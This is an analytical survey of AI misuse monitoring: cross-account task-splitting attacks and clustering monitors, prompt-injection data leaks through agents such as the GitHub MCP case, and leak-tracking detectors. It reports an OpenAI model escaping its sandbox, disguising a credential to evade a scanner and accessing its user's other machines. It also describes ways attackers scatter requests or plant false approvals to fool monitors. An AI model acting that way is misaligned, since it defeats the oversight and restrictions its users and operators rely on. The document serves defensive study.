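A conversation monitor cannot connect a user's new conversation to earlier ones. In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested monitors that follow a user across conversations. They began with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta that judges one prompt at a time. Its AUC on split tasks was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUC to 76%.

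Their first user-level monitor gave a classifier a window of the user's latest prompts, fewer than 100. It worked well when about half the prompts were harmful. But an attacker who also sends many harmless prompts pushes the harmful ones out of that window.

The second monitor kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they were, and had a language model judge them together. Spice, the port-scan detector from 2002, similarly kept unusual packets longer than ordinary ones.

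Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, of which 20 belong to an attack and are spread evenly among the rest. The latest 30 prompts would include one or two of those 20. If the monitor instead picked the 30 prompts that score highest on a detector with an AUC of 76%, about six would belong to the attack. This rough estimate assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of the same width.

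That is four times as many, but the other 24 are harmless prompts that look suspicious. An honest user with 400 prompts would also fill the buffer with 30 suspicious-looking ones. Detecting the attack therefore takes a more capable model, one that can recognize that six of the prompts in the buffer serve a common purpose. In the experiment, the buffer raised the AUC of the small guard model only from 76% to 79%, but it raised the AUC of the much larger Llama 3 70B from 71% to 86%. Diluting the attack with harmless prompts still caused many more false positives with every classifier.

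The buffer also depends on linkage, because an attacker with several accounts can divide the prompts among them.

### Matching requests across accounts

In 2026 Brown and colleagues built an attack that does divide its work this way, to test defenses against it. A weak model supervises several stronger agents in different accounts, and each agent sees only its own small task. The weak model solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught this attack only 20% of the time, though it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation.

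Their defense is a stateful monitor that looks for related requests from all accounts as they arrive:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor rates how suspicious the request and its conversation are, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** A second model converts the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
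4. **Add up the top scores.** Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the k highest scores and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. It also requires at least k conversations above a minimum score, so that one very suspicious conversation is not enough.
5. **Escalate.** If the cluster passes both tests, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations and decides whether to refuse it. The monitor also escalates a request whose own score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal.

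The following example uses invented numbers. Here k is 3, and the three highest earlier scores must each be above 0.4 and add up to more than 1.4. All five requests fall into the same cluster.

| Request | Account | Its own score | Total of the three highest earlier scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.45 | 0 | allowed |
| 2 | B | 0.20 | 0.45 | allowed |
| 3 | C | 0.50 | 0.65 | allowed |
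| 4 | D | 0.55 | 1.15 | allowed |
| 5 | E | 0.15 | 1.50 | sent for review |

Request 5 looks the least suspicious, but the requests from accounts A, C and D trigger a review of it. If account E belongs to an unrelated programmer working on something similar, the reviewing model has to detect that.

Clusters keep the computation manageable. Comparing every pair of 100,000 earlier conversations would take about five billion comparisons, so regrouping them all for each new request is impractical. If the conversations form 1,000 clusters, a new request needs only 1,000 comparisons. The reading model is the slow part, but it processes so few requests that the delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

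Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding attacks among public records of coding and web agents. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
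| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The new monitor was better at both levels of traffic and detected attacks sooner. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps instead of 37.

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service would still wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, it would wrongly refuse about 400. Attacks are probably a far smaller share of conversations on a real service, so nearly all its refusals would affect honest users, for the same reason that most alerts in Axelsson's small office were false. These errors also matter more than false alerts in a security team's queue, because the service refuses the user before anyone has checked.

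The detection figures are also based on a lenient standard. An attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker could try again.

Brown and colleagues say that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures in the table don't show this clearly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. They do show that the new monitor gets worse. To detect 85% of attacks, it had to refuse roughly 3% of harmless conversations at the lower level of traffic and 4.3% at the higher one. A likely reason is that more harmless traffic puts more harmless but suspicious-looking conversations into every cluster. A large public service would have much more harmless traffic than either test.

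### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names and could see the scores and clusters the monitor assigned to each request.

They found two main weaknesses. Superficial rewording could scatter one attack over several neighboring clusters, so that no cluster accumulated enough evidence. Ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters, removing duplicates, and showing the reading model only the most suspicious entries.

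The attackers also tried to deceive the reading model by planting false approvals in the text it would read. The monitor detected this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It detected all 29 sessions in which an attacker split a task within one conversation.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. An attacker usually tries many variants before one works, often from several accounts. Those variants land in the same clusters, so failed attempts make the attack easier to detect. Someone who develops the jailbreak elsewhere and uses it only once would leave much less evidence. The researchers say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

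### Two identical logs

Clustering finds requests that resemble each other, which is some evidence that they belong to the same task. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether any monitor could do better than clustering when an attacker uses accounts that the service cannot link.

A simple example, adapted from theirs, has three requests for short pieces of code. The service's log contains only the first column.

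| Log entry | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1 asks for code that finds customer files | a thief | an archivist |
| Account 2 asks for code that compresses a folder | the same thief | a student |
| Account 3 asks for code that uploads an archive | the same thief | a web designer |

In the first case, the thief combines the three answers into a program for stealing data. In the second, three strangers each use one answer in their own work. The cases differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the service, so the logs are identical.

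A monitor that decides from the log must therefore act the same way in both cases. If it allows all three requests, the thief gets his program. If it blocks one, it also blocks an honest user in the second case. More computing power does not help, and neither does perfect knowledge of what each piece of code can do. Sun and colleagues prove that embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and draft answers don't help either, because the service calculates them from the same log. Schneider's argument about programs that send the digit 0 has the same form.

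Some monitors can still be useful. A log cannot prove that accounts pool their answers, but it may provide evidence for or against it. How well a monitor can work depends on the behavior of honest users.

A monitor can stop a task by blocking just one of the task's pieces. But if it cannot tell the attacker's request from honest requests for the same piece, it has to block those too. The 91 tasks in the experiments require 365 pieces, about four each. If there is one honest request for every piece, stopping all the tasks means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%.

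Suppose stopping every task would cost D honest refusals, and the service will accept only B. The lowest success rate that any monitor can force on the attacker is then

1 − B/D

If the service refuses 1% of honest requests, B is 3.65 and the attacker still succeeds at least 1 − 3.65/91 = 96% of the time.

These attacks are much easier to stop if honest users return regularly under the same accounts. A monitor can then allow the familiar accounts and block new ones that ask for a critical piece. In a test with the real set of honest requests, this stopped every attack and refused only 0.8% of those requests. When every honest user also had a new account, stopping every attack required refusing 17.5% of honest requests.

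Retries largely remove this advantage. Suppose a task needs four critical pieces, and a monitor blocks each request for one with probability 1/2. An attacker with one attempt at each piece gets all four with probability 1/16, or about 6%. With up to five independent attempts at each, the probability is (1 − 1/32)^4, or 88%. The service could block an account after several refusals, but that achieves little if the attacker can open another. In the favorable case with regular users, Sun and colleagues calculate that the attacker's success rate rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

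### Testing ten policies

The experiments used 91 harmful programming tasks that two commercial models had refused and that a weaker model without safeguards could not complete by itself. For the 365 pieces, Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 matched requests for the same functions in harmless contexts and checked that the resulting code passed the same tests. A policy was acceptable only if it refused at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones.

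They compared ten policies, including no defense. One policy had an exact list of which piece each request would provide, which is unrealistic. The table shows some of the results when the attacker had one attempt, along with those for a hypothetical monitor that knows who receives each answer.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
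| Summary of earlier requests, judged with the new one | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% (over the limit) |
| Exact list, one history for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% (over the limit) |
| Exact list, separate history for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

None of the realistic policies stopped many attacks while staying within the limits. On 11 further groups of tasks new to them, the policies that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

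Several monitors could separate the attackers' original requests from the matched ones almost perfectly, but only because all the matched requests happened to share a 162-character opening. After Sun and colleagues deleted it, the monitors did about as well as guessing, though most could still distinguish both kinds from unrelated requests.

The attackers also learned from refusals. In simulations, a program whose only feedback was which of its requests the service allowed reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach. The service gets no comparable feedback, because a refusal does not reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

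These results do not contradict the better ones for clustering. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, most of which had little in common with the attacks, whereas Sun and colleagues compared attacks with honest requests for exactly the same functions. Sun and colleagues' version of the clustering monitor also read only the requests, while the original reads the agents' actions as well, so its failure is not a direct test of the original.

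How much the limits matter in practice depends on how common matched requests are. If they make up a share p of honest traffic, then

share of honest requests refused = p × share of matched requests refused + (1 − p) × share of others refused

If one honest request in 1,000 is of this kind, even the policy that refuses 22.3% of matched requests would refuse only about 220 honest requests in a million. But those refusals would all affect people who do this kind of programming. The policy also relies on an exact list that no real service has. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real value of p, and the experiments do not estimate it.

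An attack on a particular organization may also be easier to detect than these tasks. Few honest users would examine the same company's servers in the same week, so several accounts doing so stand out. The hardest tasks to detect are those made of generic pieces that many people need.

### Identity checks, fees and limits on use

The result applies to a service that bases its decisions on its own log. It no longer applies if the service finds out who is behind the accounts, makes new accounts expensive, or controls what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks.

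Services can already link some accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which did not immediately comment. The exchanges came from over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, an average of about 43,000 per account. An operation of that size gives a service far more chances to notice shared habits than four or five requests, each from a different account.

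Checking identity documents or payment details would link more accounts, since one person could no longer open dozens under invented names. But the service would hold a record of who asked what, including questions about illness, politics or the law. People without suitable documents or with good reasons to stay anonymous would lose access. A well-funded attacker could still pay other people to open accounts.

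Fees have a similar weakness. If a task has four pieces, each piece takes up to five attempts, and every attempt uses a new account with a $20 deposit, the attacker pays at most $400. That may deter a teenager but not a government, and the $20 could keep out an honest student in a poor country. A waiting period for new accounts costs less money but delays every new customer.

A service can control use without knowing everyone's identity. It can run code only in a closed test environment, restrict what its agents may connect to, or reserve certain functions for approved users. If the thief's three pieces of code ran only on the service's own machines, with no way to reach a company's files, combining them would achieve little. The same restriction would prevent the archivist from using the code on her archive, and it would not stop anyone from copying answers that are useful as plain text.

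Even a service that links all its own accounts has a record of only part of what an attacker does. Anthropic notes that it could observe the GTG-1002 operation only through the attackers' use of Claude. If an attacker sends some requests to one company and the rest to another, neither has the complete log, and the two competitors would have to share their customers' conversations to assemble it.

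## Data leaving through an AI agent over several turns, from 2024

The attackers who split harmful tasks into pieces were customers of the AI services they used and wrote the requests themselves. An attacker can also steal data through someone else's AI agent without logging in to it.

An AI agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The attacker's text is dangerous because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and can follow instructions in a document as if they came from the user. Security researchers call such planted instructions an indirect prompt injection.

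Many useful agents have all three. An email assistant can read its owner's inbox, receive messages from strangers, and send replies. The owner granted each permission on purpose, so a monitor that checks one tool call at a time would find each call permitted.

### How a public bug report exposed private files

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an agent leaked data from a user's private repositories. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus and reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The attack had five stages:

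1. The attacker posts a bug report in the user's public repository, as anyone may do. The report contains instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open bug reports.
3. The agent reads them, including the attacker's.
4. It follows the planted instructions and reads the user's private repositories.
5. It proposes a change to the public repository and includes what it found, where anyone can read it.

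The leaked text included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The tools all worked as intended, and Invariant Labs says GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching its server software. Claude Desktop, the application used, asks users by default to approve each tool call, but many choose "always allow" and stop checking.

Researchers had found similar flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 that let instructions in an email make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The theft succeeded only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyzes a later attack that needed no click. The data left automatically through a Microsoft service that Copilot was allowed to contact, so a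 list of approved destinations did not stop it. Microsoft fixed that flaw too and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the request that carried the stolen data might not appear in any log on the victim's computer or at their company. Detecting such a leak requires a record of the agent's tool calls.

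### Rules about the order of tool calls

Schneider's two-state machine, which forbids sending after reading, would stop the GitHub attack. It would also block most of a programming agent's work, because the agent could not propose any change after reading a file.

Invariant Labs suggests a narrower rule that allows an agent to use only one repository per session. In the demonstration, the agent started with the public repository, so the rule would have blocked its first attempt to read a private one. Like the Chinese Wall policy, this rule depends on what the agent has already opened. It hinders developers whose work spans two repositories, and it does not prevent an agent from emailing the contents of a single private one.

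Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose a more general detector that would sit between an agent and its tools. It would work in three steps:

1. It converts each tool call into 20 numbers. These describe, for example, the kind of action, how sensitive its parameters are, and whether the call carries data from an earlier one.
2. A hidden Markov model, the kind of model that once did well on system calls, assigns each call to one of six stages of an attack. The stages are reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other agents or servers) and exfiltration.
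3. Five rules examine the stages of the latest ten calls. The most relevant one blocks a call that sends out data if the agent read that data at a late stage no more than five calls earlier.

Narayan and colleagues apply this to the GitHub case as follows:

| Tool call | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the repositories | 1, reconnaissance | allowed |
| Read the bug report | 3, injection | allowed |
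| Read a private file | 4, escalation | allowed |
| Propose a public change | 6, exfiltration | blocked |

ChainWatch is a design on paper that nobody had yet put into operation, and Narayan and colleagues had no labelled sessions to test it on. They analysed five attack scenarios from earlier research, using values they chose themselves. Their analyses don't always follow their own rules. For instance, a jump of two stages should raise a warning, but the second call in the table makes such a jump without raising one. In another scenario, they report a critical alert even though the only rule that fires is one that gives warnings.

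All five scenarios are attacks, so they provide no evidence about false alerts. Narayan and colleagues say that the rules target patterns that do not appear in harmless work. But in their first scenario, a banking agent checks the balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. A customer paying a new plumber needs the same four calls. The researchers acknowledge that another rule, about sensitive data and several servers, could flag legitimate business tasks.

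The blocking rule also depends on detecting that an outgoing call carries data from an earlier call, which is hard once the model has reworded the data. It misses data that the agent sends out more than five calls after reading it.

*NEXUS* (2026) reports measurements for a monitor that records which sensitive items a session has exposed and flags a later call that sends data out. In one three-turn example, a sensitive item appears in the first turn and a plain network request follows in the third. The request breaks no rule by itself, so a monitor without memory of earlier turns allows it. On a benchmark of 120 sessions, the monitor with memory caught every critical turn, and the version without it caught none.

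The comparison shows that memory is necessary for these cases. The perfect score is less informative, because no single step in these cases contains the full unsafe pattern, and the benchmark's categories closely match what the monitor looks for. One category has the same name as the rule that catches it, "cross-step exfiltration".

### Tracking what a message was made from

A read followed by a send shows only that data could have leaked. Taint tracking is meant to show whether it did. It labels data from a chosen source and follows the label through everything made from that data. In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow each copy from one memory location to another, but when a language model summarizes or translates what it read, there is no copying operation to follow.

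FIDES, the system that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces, tracks labels while the agent works and uses them to decide which actions to allow. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present, instead examines the trajectory after the agent has finished and looks for evidence that particular content got through. An operator first lists the sources, such as web pages and incoming email, and the sinks, such as tools that send messages or run code. NeuroTaint then works in three steps:

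1. **Build a provenance graph.** The graph connects sources to sinks through the agent's tool calls. If the agent saves something to long-term memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it and restores the label when the agent retrieves it, even in a later session.
2. **Compare the texts.** For each sink, NeuroTaint first looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source. It then checks for shared wording, for similar meaning, and for similarity to any single passage of the source.
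3. **Test for influence.** If the texts don't match, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained nothing relevant. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

The third step is for cases where an attacker's text changes what the agent does but does not appear in what the agent sends. For example, an agent might follow a fake policy and forward customers' messages to a new address. The forwarded messages would contain none of the policy's wording.

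Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built on 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from a source to a sink. The table shows the totals and some of the categories.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a flow** | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
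| Through several rewordings | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| **Without a flow** | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Source and sink both used, but unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |

FIDES and NeuroTaint differ most on data flows that cross sessions. In one scenario, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast, and three days later a new session retrieves it and puts it in a report. FIDES kept no label from the first session, so the second looked harmless. NeuroTaint had stored the label with the forecast. This works only for memory that NeuroTaint can observe, so a note the agent saves through an unmonitored tool would lose its label.

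NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with the source. It recognizes paraphrases by their similar meaning, but independent texts about the same subject also have similar meanings. A stricter similarity threshold would reduce these errors but miss more paraphrases. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, rewording or delayed reuse had already made the connection too weak to detect.

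The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be due to how it was connected to them. FIDES also treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, which is a reasonable basis for blocking an action but a poor way to determine afterwards whether content got through. The two systems performed almost identically on InjecAgent, an older benchmark about unsafe actions.

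The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it happens after the agent has acted. A company can use it to learn what leaked and through which calls, but not to retrieve the data.

### Adding up the leak, bit by bit

A password or access key can also leave in small pieces. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. If each character of a key is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, each character contains log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a 20-character key contains 120 bits.

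Suppose an agent reveals one character of the key per turn. A filter that looks for eight consecutive characters of the key in one reply never fires, even after the agent has revealed all 20. A monitor that adds up the bits revealed across replies and allows 32 in total would block the sixth reply, which would bring the total to 36. The thief would then have five characters and still have to guess the other 15.

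This assumes that the monitor can measure exactly how much each reply reveals. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, use a trained model to estimate it. For each reply, their monitor, NIMBUS, compares the real secret with 16 decoys and calculates how well each fits the reply, given the conversation so far. If the real secret gets a share p of the total weight, their formula for the reply's score simplifies to

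score in bits = log₂(17 × p)

If the reply gives no clue, all 17 candidates fit equally well, so p is 1/17 and the score is 0. If p is 1/2, the score is about 3.1 bits. Because p cannot exceed 1, no reply can score more than log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. NIMBUS adds up the scores, removes suspicious words from replies once the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

The ceiling delays detection in the example:

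| Turn | Bits actually revealed | Highest possible NIMBUS total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 20.4 |
| 6 | 36 | 24.5 |
| 7 | 42 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 48 | 32.7 |

NIMBUS would therefore cross a 32-bit budget on turn eight at the earliest, after seven characters had leaked. That budget still protects most of the key, but shorter secrets need a much smaller one. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, and the answer to "Is the company about to be sold?" contains at most one bit.

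### Why the NIMBUS budget is not a guarantee

A budget can guarantee a limit only if the measured amount is never less than the real one. The DNS detector of Paxson and colleagues met this condition because it measured an upper limit on the data that queries could carry. The composition rules of differential privacy likewise add up proven limits. NIMBUS uses an estimate that tends to be too low, since the method behind it gives a lower bound on the information revealed. A conversation can therefore stay within a budget of 10 bits and still reveal far more. Even a single reply that contains the entire 120-bit key scores at most 4.09. Chauhan and Revankar leave such large leaks to other detectors.

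NIMBUS was tested on 50 synthetic conversations. Each had 20 turns and included four to eight attempts to leak a small part of a secret. The budget was 10 bits.

| Detector | Conversations detected | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the secret's text | 0% | 0% |
| Planted credentials | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, judging each turn | 12% | 4% |
| NIMBUS | 90% | 0% |

NIMBUS intervened on turn nine on average. The conversations it missed ended before the total reached the level at which it acts. The 90% result comes from only 50 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, even for conversations just like these.

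Every conversation in the set contained leaks, so the test does not show how quickly a conversation without leaks would use up the budget. If each harmless reply were mistakenly scored at 0.1 bits, a user would reach the 10-bit limit after 100 replies.

Chauhan and Revankar describe two further gaps. The total resets to zero with each new conversation unless the operator stores it. The prototype also ignores what the agent writes in tool calls, which they consider a severe blind spot. In the GitHub case, the private data leaked through a tool call.

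*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured disclosures between cooperating agents over 20 turns, without a deliberate effort to make leaks build up slowly, and found no evidence of sustained accumulation. In one set of measurements, the agents had disclosed protected information in 32% of 970 runs by the last turn. Of the first disclosures, 60% came between turns one and three, but about a fifth came after turn ten.

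The timing may partly reflect the test's design, because each turn after the first followed a script. Agents disclosed data 25.9% of the time when asked to confirm something, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. The results are a good reason for operators to watch the first few turns closely, but they do not show how well an attacker would do by deliberately asking for small pieces.

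### Planted keys and a budget for each file

An operator can also plant fake passwords or keys, called canary credentials or honeytokens, where the agent can see them. No legitimate task needs them, so their appearance in an outgoing message is strong evidence of a leak, and the operator does not have to judge whether the rest of the conversation was suspicious.

If the agent can see m real credentials and k fake ones, and a thief takes one at random, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as

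k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake credential. With one real key, four fake ones and a β of 1%, the chance of detecting the theft is 4/5 × 0.99, or about 79%. The formula assumes that the thief cannot tell real keys from fake ones. If a note beside one key connects it to the company's payment system, the thief has no reason to take another. Fake keys also don't help detect the theft of other data, such as salary records or a merger plan, unless the thief takes a fake key as well.

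*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disclosure budgets to limit how much data is revealed to the AI model itself. A company may want a cloud model to plan work on its files without showing it their contents. PlanTwin runs on the company's own computer and gives the model only short descriptions, such as "code file" or "payment module". The local computer then carries out the plan on the real files.

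A few such descriptions can identify a file even if each is vague. In a test with 15 candidate files, an attacker who knew only a file's type picked the right one 33.5% of the time. Adding the file's role raised this to 78.6%, and using all the disclosed details raised it to 94.1%. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

PlanTwin therefore counts each new detail it reveals about a file against that file's budget. The file's type uses 0.5 points, its role 2, each label for its contents 1, and each link to another file 3. Suppose a file has a budget of 6 points, and PlanTwin has already revealed its type, its role and two labels to the model, using 4.5. PlanTwin would still reveal another label, but not a link, which would bring the total to 7.5.

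When Yu and colleagues kept the same budgets across a series of 58 tasks, the budgets ran out in all ten areas of work they tested. Average plan quality fell by only 0.8%, but the score for coding tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because those tasks used the same files repeatedly. No password, key or other listed secret reached the model. The points are a practical estimate of how identifying each detail is, and Yu and colleagues say the budget is not a full information-theoretic guarantee.

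### Honest work that also reads and sends

If a developer asked an agent to read the bug reports in a private repository and publish a summary for customers, a read-then-send rule would fire. NeuroTaint would correctly report that private text reached a public page. A leakage total that covered the bug reports would rise with every detail in the summary, and only the planted credentials would produce no signal.

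Cai and colleagues tested whether another model could review these alerts. NeuroTaint sent Claude Opus 4.6 alerts for 203 scenarios, of which 187 contained real flows. Claude dismissed all 16 false alerts and judged 179 of the real flows unsafe. But the test counted every real flow as something to block, so it did not measure whether Claude would allow the developer's summary.

An agent's trajectory usually includes the user's request, which gives a reviewer one advantage over a security team that monitors employees. In the GitHub case, the user asked about bug reports in a public repository, and nothing in that request called for reading private repositories. Comparing the request with the agent's actions helps less when the request is broad, such as "deal with the open bug reports", because fixing a bug might require private code.

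### Blocking the flow by design

An operator can also block certain data flows without detecting an attack. FIDES does this with information-flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data and enforces a policy that limits where data with each label may go. In the GitHub case, a policy could prevent the agent from putting anything derived from a private repository into a public one. The planted instructions might still mislead the model, but its final call to write the private data to the public repository would fail.

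If the model read everything directly, one private file could restrict everything it did afterwards. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding selected information from the model, so the agent can pass it along without reading it. According to the paper, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, but was modestly less useful than unprotected agents.

The base rate matters much less here than for a detector, because the system does not have to pick out rare attacks from many harmless sessions. But the policy also restricts honest users. The developer's public summary breaks the same policy as the theft, so she would need an exception. An operator who asks users to approve exceptions has to keep the requests rare enough that people still read them.

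The protection also depends on correct labels and on what the policy covers. If the agent saves a private file to memory without its label, it may treat the file as public in a later session. FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choice of action, such as whether it sends a message.

Detection and blocking can use the same data labels. A company could block agents from sending out any passwords or customer records, and monitor transfers of less sensitive files that employees often need to share. Chauhan and Revankar also suggest combining their leakage scores with explicit labels on credentials, documents and the results of tool calls.

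## Sequence monitoring of AI agents in real use, from 2025

Researchers built most of the tests in the last two sections themselves. Companies that monitor working agents have published much less. In 2026, however, OpenAI and the cloud database company Snowflake described monitors that read an agent's whole trajectory. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the investigations show in some detail which warnings people had and how they responded.

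### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. After OpenAI let some staff use the model, it began doing things that the company's earlier evaluations had not revealed.

In one incident, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

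In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognize it. It wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Anyone who read the session would have seen this, but the scanner checked only for credentials.

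OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long sessions, and built a monitor. The monitor reads the entire trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

The user usually knows best what she asked for, but she also wants the task finished and may dismiss an alert too quickly. An automated test with thousands of agents may have no user watching.

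OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says, without giving numbers, that they caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. A stricter reviewer might not call one of the missed cases low severity, because in it the model, for no good reason, logged in to its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter colleagues' machines.

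Every replayed situation came from known misbehavior, so the test does not measure a false-positive rate and provides little evidence about kinds of misbehavior that nobody had noticed. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake does give numbers. Its detector mainly looks for people who direct an agent toward hacking or other unauthorized activity, and it works in five steps:

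1. It removes identities and other sensitive data. If a final scan still finds some, the detector rejects the whole session instead of analyzing part of it.
2. It arranges the messages, tool calls and results in one ordered sequence.
3. It splits long sessions into overlapping segments.
4. A triage stage selects items for a separate adjudication stage, which examines them more closely.
5. It combines the findings from all segments into one result for the session, which a person can then review.

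If a model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the detector records a failure rather than treating the session as harmless.

The overlap in step 3 solves the same problem as overlapping time windows. If each segment has 100 events and shares 20 with the next, any two events up to 20 places apart appear together in at least one segment. But a file read and an upload 150 places apart never appear in the same segment, so only step 5 could connect them. Snowflake does not give its segment lengths or say whether step 5 can combine signs that are weak in every segment.

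Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged at Snowflake itself:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision is therefore 21/610, or about 3.4%. Even if all 28 unsettled sessions were genuine, it would be only 8.0%. Most of the false positives were security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and similar work that involves the same actions as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence could replace knowing what the person was allowed to do.

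The review cannot show how many cases the detector missed, because reviewers examined only flagged sessions. The table is compatible with the detector having found every case, half of them (if it missed another 21) or 1% (if it missed 2,100). Snowflake also doesn't say how many sessions the detector screened to produce the 610, so readers cannot calculate its false-positive rate. The company says the figures do not represent accuracy in production.

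In its plans for the next phase, Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy with faster models but doesn't say what data they were tested on. Of the 582 sessions that reviewers either confirmed or cleared, 561 were authorized, so a program that labeled every session authorized would be 96.4% accurate while missing all 21 unauthorized sessions.

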